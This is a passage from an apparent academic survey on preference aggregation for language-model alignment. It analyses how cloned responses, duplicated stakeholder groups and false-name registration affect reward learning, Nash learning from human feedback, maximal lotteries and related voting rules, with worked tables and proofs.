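One dataset covered food, art and romance, and a second added "restaurants" as a near-copy of food. Each contained 1,000 comparisons. Standard reward learning rated romance highest on the first dataset and art highest on the second. With the weighted method, the average reward for each of the three original topics stayed roughly the same across the two datasets.

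A Borda calculation predicts the switch from romance to art. If annotators always follow their stated tastes and a response scores one half against itself, romance gets 1.6, art 1.5 and food 1.4. Adding a second version of food gives romance another 0.4 and art another 0.7, so art leads by 2.2 to 2.0. The maximal lottery would stay at 40 per cent for romance, 20 per cent for art and 40 per cent for food and restaurants combined, provided the simulated annotators treated food and restaurants as the same topic.

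The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say it does not show how common the problem is. Their method also requires choosing a feature space. They tried a unit cube and a region nearer to the observed responses, and romance still ranked first in both. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen embedding and distance. If the embedding places two answers close together although people disagree sharply about them, the method will treat a real alternative as partly redundant.

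### What the KL penalty changes

Munos and colleagues use a KL penalty in NLHF because the preference model may be more accurate on responses like those the reference policy produces, and because a developer may want to stay close to a policy known to be safe. The penalty also changes how the equilibrium responds to clones.

Let μ be the reference policy and τ the strength of the penalty. At the equilibrium π, each response's probability is proportional to

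μ(y) × exp(P(y over π) / τ).

This has the same form as the optimal policy in RLHF, with the reward replaced by the chance that people prefer y to a response from π itself. Better responses become more likely, but the probability of worse ones doesn't fall to zero, which is why *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, an older concept for players who choose imperfectly. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that this equilibrium gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference policy.

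Now suppose that C is a cluster of identical responses. Every member has the same chance v of beating π, so adding the formula over the cluster makes its total probability proportional to

μ(C) × exp(v / τ),

where μ(C) is the reference policy's total probability for the cluster. The payoffs of the other responses also depend only on the cluster's total. The equations are therefore the same as if C were one response with reference probability μ(C), and they have only one solution. Adding a copy leaves the other responses alone if the copy takes its reference probability from within the cluster. If it brings extra reference probability, the outcome changes.

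Suppose there are two responses, x and y, 60 per cent of people prefer x, and the reference assigns each a probability of one half. The table shows the probability of x before and after adding an exact copy of y.

| Penalty τ | Before the copy | Copy shares y's half of the reference | Reference gives all three responses a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
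| 0.1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 57.6% |
| 0.5 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 37.9% |

The reference's count of the copies matters more as the penalty gets stronger. At τ = 0.5, counting y twice makes the policy favour y even though most people prefer x.

A language model used as the reference already assigns some probability to every paraphrase it can produce. Adding another paraphrase to the comparison data doesn't change those probabilities, so it doesn't affect the equilibrium if the preference model is accurate. Fine-tuning the reference on many versions of one answer probably would affect the equilibrium, because it would raise the total probability of those versions.

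The penalty also softens the near-tie problem. Return to y, y′ and z, let the reference give z one half, and let y′ take half of y's reference probability when it joins. The probability of z changes as follows:

| Penalty τ | z before y′ joins | z after y′ joins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 37.8% | 59.0% |
| 0.1 | 48.8% | 50.2% |

A general bound explains the pattern. If a change alters each preference probability by at most ε and leaves the reference unchanged, the total probability of any set of responses moves by at most ε/(2τ).

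To prove this, let π and π′ be the equilibria before and after the change, and let D be the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Taking logarithms of the two equilibrium formulas and subtracting gives

τ × [KL(π, π′) + KL(π′, π)] ≤ ε × D.

The terms for the two policies playing each other cancel, because one policy's gain is the other's loss. By Pinsker's inequality, the sum in square brackets is at least D². So D is at most ε/τ, and the probability of any set of responses changes by at most ε/(2τ).

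We can apply the bound to a near-copy by comparing it with an exact copy that has the same reference probability. The exact copy leaves the probabilities of the outside responses unchanged, so the near-copy can change them by at most ε/(2τ), however close the contests are. A larger τ tightens this bound but also keeps the policy closer to the reference. At τ = 0.1, z's probability barely changes when y′ is added, but the policy has also barely moved from the reference's even split. At τ = 0.01, the bound is too large to limit the change in this example.

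### Near-duplicate stakeholders

The theorems of Delemazure and of Procaccia and colleagues cover only responses, not the addition of a group of people who nearly agree with an existing group. Similarity weights for responses do not by themselves justify giving similar people less weight. The bound for the penalised equilibrium does apply when such a group is added, because it covers any change to the preference table.

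Unlike a copied response, a copied stakeholder group adds weight. If newcomers make up a share t of the total weight after they join, each margin becomes a weighted average of the old margin and theirs, so it moves by at most 2t. If the newcomers' margins differ from an existing group's by at most η, each resulting margin differs from what an exact copy would produce by at most t × η. When the margins are large compared with these changes, exact and near-exact copies have similar, small effects on the equilibrium. Near ties, both can have large effects, which can also differ greatly from each other.

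The next table compares the effect of adding five newcomers to two populations. The first is the earlier one, with groups of 40, 35 and 25 people and margins of 0.20 to 0.50. The second has 300 people. The rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b have 53 supporters each, and their three reversals have 47 each, so every margin in the cycle is only 0.02. In both populations, the newcomers either copy group 3's ranking of c, a, b exactly or swap its last two places.

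| Newcomers | Large margins: a, b, c | Small margins: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 20, 30 | 33.3 each |
| Five who rank c, a, b | 42.9, 23.8, 33.3 | 4.3, 47.8, 47.8 |
| Five who rank c, b, a | 47.4, 26.3, 26.3 | 7.7, 84.6, 7.7 |

No option's share of the policy changes by more than about seven percentage points when margins are large. When margins are small, five newcomers who make up 1.6 per cent of the people change the policy substantially, and the result depends heavily on whether they are exact copies. All five rank c first in both cases, but c's share rises to 47.8 per cent with exact copies and falls to 7.7 per cent with near-copies.

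No majority changes direction in either population. The probabilities depend on the ratios between the margins, and when the margins are small, a few votes can change those ratios a lot. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes the same sensitivity when maximal lotteries rank AI models using a blend of two populations, one where a single model beats the others and one where the preferences form a cycle. Two nearly identical blends can produce quite different lotteries even if every majority points the same way in both. The paper proposes choosing the lottery with the best worst-case guarantee over a range of plausible blends.

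A KL penalty limits these effects as well. Newcomers with weight t change each preference probability by at most t, so they can move the penalised policy by at most t/(2τ). For the five newcomers among 305 people and τ = 0.1, this limit is 8.2 percentage points. Without the penalty, b gained as much as 51 points.

Nash bargaining responds more smoothly to a near-copy, even without a penalty. In the earlier two-group case, where each group values only its own response, adding an exact copy of A raises the probability of a from 50 to 66.7 per cent. Adding a near-copy that values b at 0.05 instead of 0 raises it to 65.8 per cent, so making the copy slightly different removes little of the gain from adding it.

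## Who could gain by redrawing the groups, and what would prevent it?

A developer can choose how to draw the groups, a constituency can register as several bodies, and anyone who contributes responses can add variants of the one they favour. A safeguard against one of these tactics often does not prevent the others.

### The developer who draws the partition

A developer using Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) gains nothing by redrawing the groups if they are weighted by head count and their averages are exact, but can choose the outcome if every group has equal weight. In the running example, groups of 40, 35 and 25 people rank three responses a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b respectively. Listing any one group as three bodies and the others as one each gives that group 60 per cent of the weight, so its favourite response becomes certain. The developer can therefore get a, b or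 c from the same 100 people, and each list could look reasonable, for instance if it divides nurses by ward but leaves doctors as one group.

If all groups must be the same size, as electoral districts roughly are, weighting groups equally is the same as weighting them by head count. This removes the developer's power to change the outcome by redrawing groups only if the group averages are exact. If each group reports its majority's verdict instead of an average, the boundaries matter again, and just over a quarter of the people can still decide the outcome.

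Another safeguard is to fix the groups and weights before anyone knows which responses they favour. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, study a setting where this matters because nobody has set the weights explicitly. A language model judges a travel plan for several people with conflicting wishes and gives it a single score. The score implies some weighting of the travellers, which can change from one evaluation to the next.

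In one study, researchers rewrote each of 60 plans for groups of two to eight travellers in 55 ways that left its content unchanged. In one case, changing the order in which the plan discussed three travellers moved a judge's score from 3.5 to 5.5. The researchers then had a judge state a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveller. With eight travellers, drift in the weights moved a plan's score by 14 per cent of a standard deviation on average, and by 38 per cent at the 95th percentile. This drift accounted for only 2 to 7 per cent of the total variation in scores.

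Their method sets the weights from the travellers' requests before it scores any plan. Each traveller gets a difficulty score d, which rises with the number and strictness of their requirements, and a weight proportional to exp(d/τ), where τ controls how unequal the weights are. In their example, traveller A has four strict requirements and two preferences, B has two preferences, and C has two of each. The difficulty scores are 5, 1 and 3, and with τ = 2 the weights are 67, 9 and 24 per cent.

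Zheng and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 requests with this reward and tested it on 650 others. It scored 7.07 for group utility and 49.8 for fairness, compared with 6.50 and 46.4 for a model trained on a judge's overall score. But their method also estimates each traveller's satisfaction separately and checks facts with tools. They didn't train a version with both features but equal weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much the fixed weights contributed.

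Fixing the weighting formula in advance stops a judge or developer from adjusting the weights to suit a particular response. But travellers can still change the weights, because they supply the requests that the formula uses. If A registers a second time with the same requirements, the two entries together get 80 per cent of the weight instead of 67. If B invents two strict requirements, B's weight rises from 9 to 21 per cent.

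### The constituency that registers several times

Conitzer (2008), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out which voting rules remain possible when anyone can cast extra votes under false names at no cost. He required a rule to treat all votes alike and all alternatives alike, and to ensure that nobody does better by abstaining or casting additional votes.

A short argument shows that this leaves little when there are two alternatives, x and y. Let p(i, j) be the probability of x when i votes favour x and j favour y.

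- Abstaining must never help, so another supporter cannot lower the probability of x: p(i + 1, j) ≥ p(i, j).
- Extra votes must never help, so a supporter who has already voted cannot raise it by voting again: p(i + 1, j) ≤ p(i, j) if i is at least 1.

Together these mean that p(i, j) is the same for every i ≥ 1. The same argument for supporters of y shows that it doesn't depend on j either, for j ≥ 1. The rule's result can therefore depend only on whether each side has any supporters. The rule can choose what everyone wants if they all agree, but otherwise it has to toss a fair coin, even when the vote is 99 to 1.

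With more than two alternatives, the most responsive rule that Conitzer's conditions allow draws two at random, then picks the one that everyone prefers or tosses a coin if people disagree. In the running example people disagree about every pair, so each response has a one-third chance of being selected, whatever the sizes of the three groups. The rule can also select an alternative that everyone ranks below another. If everyone prefers x to y but people disagree about how z compares with both, x is selected with probability one half, z with probability one third, and y with probability one sixth.

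The egalitarian rule, which maximises the gain of the worst-off group, ignores exact copies, but a group can still gain by registering a false identity with different preferences. Suppose group A values only response a, group B values only b, and the rule gives each response a probability of one half. If A registers a fictitious body that values a at 0.5 instead of 1, that body becomes the worst off, and the rule raises the probability of a to two thirds.

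Conitzer's result assumes that false identities are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose instead that each additional vote has a cost. For two alternatives, the best rule then becomes more likely to choose the majority's favourite as the number of voters grows. The result is much less favourable if voters can share the cost of false identities. A constituency with shared funds can do this, so a small registration fee would deter individuals more than organisations.

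### When a fixed total weight is not enough

Exact copies have no effect in NLHF if a constituency's bodies share a fixed total weight. This safeguard can fail where a player's influence depends on being pivotal, which means turning a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it.

*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies decisions that pass when their supporters' total weight reaches a quota. It measures power mainly by the Shapley–Shubik index. If players join a coalition one at a time in random order, a player's index is the probability that their arrival brings the total weight up to the quota.

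Three players have a weight of 2 each. One of them splits into two players of weight 1, so the total weight stays the same.

| Quota | Share of power before the split | Combined share after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With a quota of 6, everyone has to agree, so whoever comes last is pivotal. Before the split, each of the three players comes last a third of the time. Afterwards, each of the four players comes last a quarter of the time. Two of them belong to the player who split, so that player is now pivotal half the time.

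With a quota of 5, all three original players also have to agree, because any two of them have a combined weight of only 4. After the split, though, the two players with a weight of 2 need only one of the halves, so either half can replace the other. Each half is pivotal only when it comes third, after both of the larger players, which happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders. The two halves together have 4/24, or 1/6.

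Aziz and colleagues prove that a player in a game with n players can multiply its power by at most 2n/(n + 1) by splitting in two, and can divide it by at most (n + 1)/2. With three players, these limits are 3/2 and 2, so the quotas of 6 and 5 produce the largest possible gain and loss. A player can gain more by splitting into more parts. For example, if a decision needs everyone's agreement and one of three players splits into ten, its parts together have 10/12 of the power.

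The answer can also depend on how one measures power. The Shapley–Shubik index counts the orders of arrival in which a player is pivotal, while the Banzhaf index counts the coalitions. Suppose one player has a weight of 2, four others have a weight of 1 each, and the quota is 5. Splitting the large player into two players of weight 1 reduces its combined Shapley–Shubik share from 40 to 33 per cent but raises its combined Banzhaf share from 29 to 33 per cent.

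If the two halves of a split group always vote together, every decision comes out as it did before. A group gains by splitting when the system distributes something according to power, as Aziz and colleagues assume, or when each half can hold out separately for concessions. The second condition holds in Ali's experiments with language-model representatives, where each representative can veto a plan if the rules require unanimity. Dividing a constituency's weight between two representatives does not remove the extra veto. A designer could instead give each constituency a single veto, but its representatives would then need a procedure for deciding when to use it.

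Finding a profitable split is computationally hard in the worst case, but it would be easy for a list of a dozen stakeholder groups with weights in whole percentages. Aziz and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (Rey and Rothe, 2013) shows that for the Shapley–Shubik index the problem belongs to a class believed to be harder still. However, the difficulty arises when weights are very large numbers, and Aziz and colleagues give an efficient method for modest ones.

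### Honest reports and honest registration

A method can remove the incentive to misreport preferences and still reward registering more than once, as the median does. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three evaluators rate a response at 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, and the first cannot lower the median of 6 by reporting 0. But if this evaluator opens two more accounts, the ratings become 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median falls to 3. Dividing the evaluator's original weight among the three accounts would restore the median of 6.

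Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study misreporting by a fixed set of k labelers training a policy. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can get a policy they prefer by misrepresenting their preferences when comparing responses. They show that neither *MaxMin-RLHF*, which trains for the worst-off cluster, nor the utilitarian version of Zhong and colleagues' multi-party method is strategyproof. Under the utilitarian method, a single dishonest labeler can reduce average welfare almost to zero in the worst case. In the example behind the proof, one labeler who disagrees strongly with the rest exaggerates a preference about a response feature that nobody actually cares about.

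Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare. With ten labelers, the guarantee is at most a tenth of the optimum. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must behave either like a dictatorship, which can fail everyone but the dictator, or like a choice between two fixed options, which can both be bad for everyone.

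Their own method gives up exact strategyproofness and assumes more about the problem. It describes each labeler's preferences with d numbers, one for each feature of a response, and takes the median of each number across labelers. It then picks a policy that does well even under pessimistic assumptions about the errors in these estimates. The key assumption is that the policy can adjust each feature independently of the others.

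With n comparisons per labeler, the most that a labeler can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). The loss of average welfare is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + κ × k × √(d/n),

where κ measures how poorly the data cover what the best policy would do. The second term grows with the number of labelers, so keeping it small requires the comparisons per labeler to grow faster than k². Dividing the same data among more registered labelers therefore weakens the guarantee.

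If the estimates were exact, the method would amount to a majority vote on each feature. If features are independent, as assumed, the best policy for the median labeler pushes a feature as high as possible when its median is positive and as low as possible when it is negative. A constituency that supplies more than half of the labelers, and whose members agree, would therefore decide every feature, as it would the outcome under NLHF. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly labelers feel. If seven labelers mildly like a feature and three hate it, the policy raises the feature even when this lowers average reward. The welfare guarantee can hold only for populations in which the median and the average roughly agree.

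Kim and colleagues' method, population-proportional learning, directly addresses the value of a majority. They limit what a group can achieve by misreporting, but that limit doesn't cover false registration, which has mixed effects. The next table uses the earlier example, in which each group starts with three equally weighted bodies and group 3 values its first, second and third choices at 1, 0.8 and 0.

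| Bodies for group 3 | Value to group 3, maximal lottery | Value to group 3, proportional method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

Under the maximal lottery, a group that adds bodies gains a lot if it reaches a majority but risks stopping short of one, so a cautious group might decide not to start. The proportional method removes both the large gain and the risk, because each additional body brings a small gain.

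### The supplier of response variants

Adding variants of a response doesn't change the people or their weights. In ordinary training, the model generates most of the candidate responses, so outsiders have few opportunities to add them. They have more when participants can submit statements for a group to vote on, or when companies enter their models in a public ranking. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, point out that a company can easily enter a second, slightly fine-tuned version of the same model.

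Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014), in *Cloning in Elections*, ask when a campaign manager can make a losing candidate win by adding clones. Under the Borda count, which standard reward learning resembles, the manager can succeed for at least some ordering of the clones by voters, unless every voter prefers the same rival to the candidate. Under plurality voting, it is enough that one voter ranks the candidate first.

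Sometimes the manager can succeed regardless of how the voters order the new versions. Suppose three voters rank four responses a, c, b, d and a fourth voter ranks them d, c, b, a. The table shows the Borda scores before and after the manager replaces b with three versions of it.

| Response | With one version of b | With three versions of b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 15 |
| c | 8 | 16 |
| b, best version | 4 | at most 12 |
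| d | 3 | 5 |

Now c wins, regardless of how the voters order the versions of b. All four voters prefer c to b, so each extra version of b adds four points to c's score but only three to a's. The manager made c win by copying a response that had no chance of winning, so a check for extra copies of the winner would miss the manipulation. The maximal lottery chooses a in both cases, because three of the four voters prefer it to everything else.

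Elkind and colleagues identify some other possibilities that are mostly theoretical. Under maximin, which scores each candidate by its worst head-to-head result, success can depend on voters ordering the clones in an unusual cycle. In a million random trials with five voters and 20 clones, the required pattern appeared once. They also prove that finding the cheapest successful set of clones under Borda is NP-hard when costs differ between candidates. If every clone costs the same and the manager can hope for a favourable ordering, a simple formula is enough to find it.

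Independence of clones prevents variants of a response from affecting how other responses fare, but the supplier may care which variant wins. Berker and colleagues give an example with 12 voters and two versions of one candidate, a1 and a2.

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 | a1, a2, b, c |
| 2 | a2, a1, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a2, a1 |
| 3 | c, a2, a1, b |

Plurality elects b, but would elect a1 if a2 withdrew. The single transferable vote, which is independent of clones, elects a1 in both cases, even though nine of the 12 voters prefer a2 to a1. If a1 and a2 were versions of an answer, and a1 contained a slanted detail that most people disliked, the single transferable vote would still select a1.

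Composition-consistency, which also governs the choice among clones, prevents this. Maximal lotteries satisfy it, and in this example they give a2 a probability of 1/2, b 1/6 and c 1/3. Removing a1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, and removing a2 moves its probability to a1.

Berker and colleagues also consider candidates who decide for themselves whether to run. If candidates prefer a win by a close clone to a win by anyone else, then under a clone-independent rule a candidate never does worse by running. With a composition-consistent rule, the organiser can make this obvious to the candidates by first determining which set of clones wins and only then asking its members whether they want to run. Even the worst result of running is then as good as the best result of withdrawing, because the winner will come from the set either way.

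This procedure also lets candidates check the organiser. The organiser promises each candidate who is asked that the winner will come from that candidate's set, and the candidate can verify this without trusting the rest of the count. A developer could do something similar by publishing the winning cluster of answers before selecting the final wording. The check doesn't show whether the organiser picked the right cluster.

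The members of a clone set aren't always similar in the ordinary sense. Berker and colleagues note that two extremists from opposite ends of the political spectrum form a clone set if every voter ranks both at the bottom. Exact independence of clones also doesn't reliably protect against near-copies when the contests are close.

### What the safeguards cost

Suppose the developer in the running example gives every registered body equal weight, and group 3 registers as three bodies. The next table shows, in percentages, how three safeguards would change the result.

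| Safeguard | Weight of groups 1, 2, 3 | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 20, 60 | 0, 0, 100 |
| Verified head counts | 40, 35, 25 | 50, 20, 30 |
| Fixed hierarchy, a third for each constituency | 33.3 each | 33.3 each |
| Similarity discount, exact copies sharing one weight | 33.3 each | 33.3 each |

Verified head counts stop both the constituency and the developer from gaining by redrawing the groups, provided that the group averages are exact. But verification requires collecting identifying information from people who may be giving opinions on sensitive subjects, and it risks excluding those without documents or with good reasons to stay anonymous. Organisations also have overlapping members. A nurse may belong to a union, a professional association and a patients' charity, but should be counted only once. In Nash bargaining, even with a perfect count, the result can still depend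 on the grouping when members of the same group have different gains.

A fixed hierarchy needs less information. The developer assigns weight to a few broad constituencies, and the bodies within each must share it. A new nurses' association then takes weight from other nurses, who have a reason to object if it isn't genuine. But whoever defines the constituencies still has a great deal of power. If the developer puts groups 2 and 3 into one constituency, such as "clinical staff", and gives each of the two constituencies half of the weight, groups 1, 2 and 3 get 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Response a then gets at least half of the probability and b gets none.

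Similarity discounts are meant to avoid the need for either registers or headings. One simple version divides each entry's weight by the sum of its similarities to all entries, including itself. Similarity ranges from 0 for unrelated entries to 1 for identical ones. Three identical bodies count as one, and three bodies with a similarity of 0.9 to one another count as 3/2.8, or about 1.07. But the developer must calculate similarity from what the bodies report, so a constituency can gain by making its bodies look different. If its three bodies report enough minor disagreements to lower their similarity to 0.5, they count as 1.5.

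The discount also penalises sincere agreement. If the developer applies it to individuals in the running example, the 40 people in group 1 together count as one entry, as do the 25 in group 3, so group size no longer matters. A campaign that persuaded people to agree would reduce their combined influence. Procaccia and colleagues' similarity weights for responses don't have this problem, because there is no obligation to count each response.

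Without changing the weights, the developer could publish the results under several partitions to show how much the outcome depends on the weights. Here, c gets 30 per cent under head counts, 33 per cent with equal constituencies and 100 per cent when every registered body counts equally, so readers would see that c's victory depends on the register. If one response won comfortably under every plausible partition, the argument about groups would not matter for that prompt.

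The exercise takes little compute when the developer has a table of preferences that records group membership, but much more if each partition requires training another model. It also doesn't determine which policy to deploy. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* proposes choosing the lottery with the best worst-case guarantee when the blend of populations is uncertain. Using that rule here would make the result depend on which partitions the developer includes. Developers who select partitions after seeing the results can leave out the inconvenient ones, so they should also publish the list before training begins.

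These measures work better together. A hospital that verified head counts within fixed constituencies could guarantee patients a set total weight and count each patient once within it. But the measures in the table apply only to people and their weights, so no combination of them protects against variants of responses unless the aggregation rule also handles clones.

### Is sensitivity to grouping a fault?

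Rewording a response gives nobody a new claim on the system, because the same people still want the same thing. Another person with the same view does have a claim, since the system will affect them too. On this account, a rule should ignore copied responses, but it would be unfair to ignore additional people. A rule is at fault if its result changes when only the labels change and the people stay the same.

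One objection is that some preference data records judgements of fact rather than claims. Conitzer and colleagues point out that combining many people's judgements can improve accuracy on factual questions, and that evaluators who influence one another shouldn't count as fully independent. If ten annotators all learned the dose of a drug from the same mistaken article, their ten votes are little better as evidence than one, so a discount for similarity is reasonable. But ten patients who want explanations in plain language each have a claim, which is no weaker because the other nine agree. The same dataset often contains both kinds of judgement, so a single policy on similar annotators will be wrong for some of it.

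A deeper disagreement is about whether only individuals have claims. In *Multicultural Citizenship*, Kymlicka (1995) argues that national minorities can be entitled to rights as groups, including guaranteed representation, because ordinary majority decisions about matters such as language disadvantage their culture in a way the majority never faces. In *Culture and Equality*, Barry (2001) argues against such rights and holds that equality means the same rights for every individual, whatever their culture.

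The case for groups has some force in NLHF. A linguistic community that makes up 5 per cent of the population may see the majority's favourite chosen on every prompt, including prompts about its own history and religion. Equal-group weighting would give it a real say. A defender of individual claims can reply that proportional methods also protect minorities and don't need group labels, but they would give this community only about 5 per cent of the probability. Someone who believes that a people has a special claim over how an assistant describes its own traditions will find that far too little, and will deny that the claim should shrink with the population.

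Weighting groups equally also disadvantages some individuals. It gives members of small groups more influence than members of large ones, and it can strengthen whoever speaks for a group against members who disagree.

One compromise between the two positions is to allocate votes in proportion to the square root of population, which Penrose (1946) proposed for countries in a world assembly in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting*. He reasoned that one person's chance of deciding a vote within a country falls as the country grows, but only with the square root of its size. Large countries would then have more votes than small ones, but fewer than a head count would give them.

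No compromise of this kind removes the incentive to redraw groups. If a group of n people has a weight proportional to n^β, splitting it into k equal parts multiplies its total weight by k^(1 − β). Equal-group weighting has β = 0, so splitting into four parts multiplies the weight by four. With square-root weighting, β = ½ and the same split doubles the weight. With β above 1, splitting reduces the total weight and merging increases it. Only β = 1, which is head-count weighting, is neutral. More generally, among formulas based on size alone, only weights proportional to head count are neutral for groups of every size, because neutrality requires a combined group's weight to equal the sum of its parts' weights.

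Anyone who wants to recognise group claims therefore needs a list of groups based on something other than the preference data. Anonymity, a standard requirement in voting theory, rules out giving some voters more weight than others, but Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether the same democratic norms should apply to AI. If those norms don't apply, somebody has to decide which groups to recognise and what to do when one divides. When a church splits over doctrine, the two new bodies may have equally good claims to separate recognition, or one may have been created to gain a second entry on the list. The preference comparisons can be identical in both cases, so the decision has to draw on the groups' history, institutions and membership.
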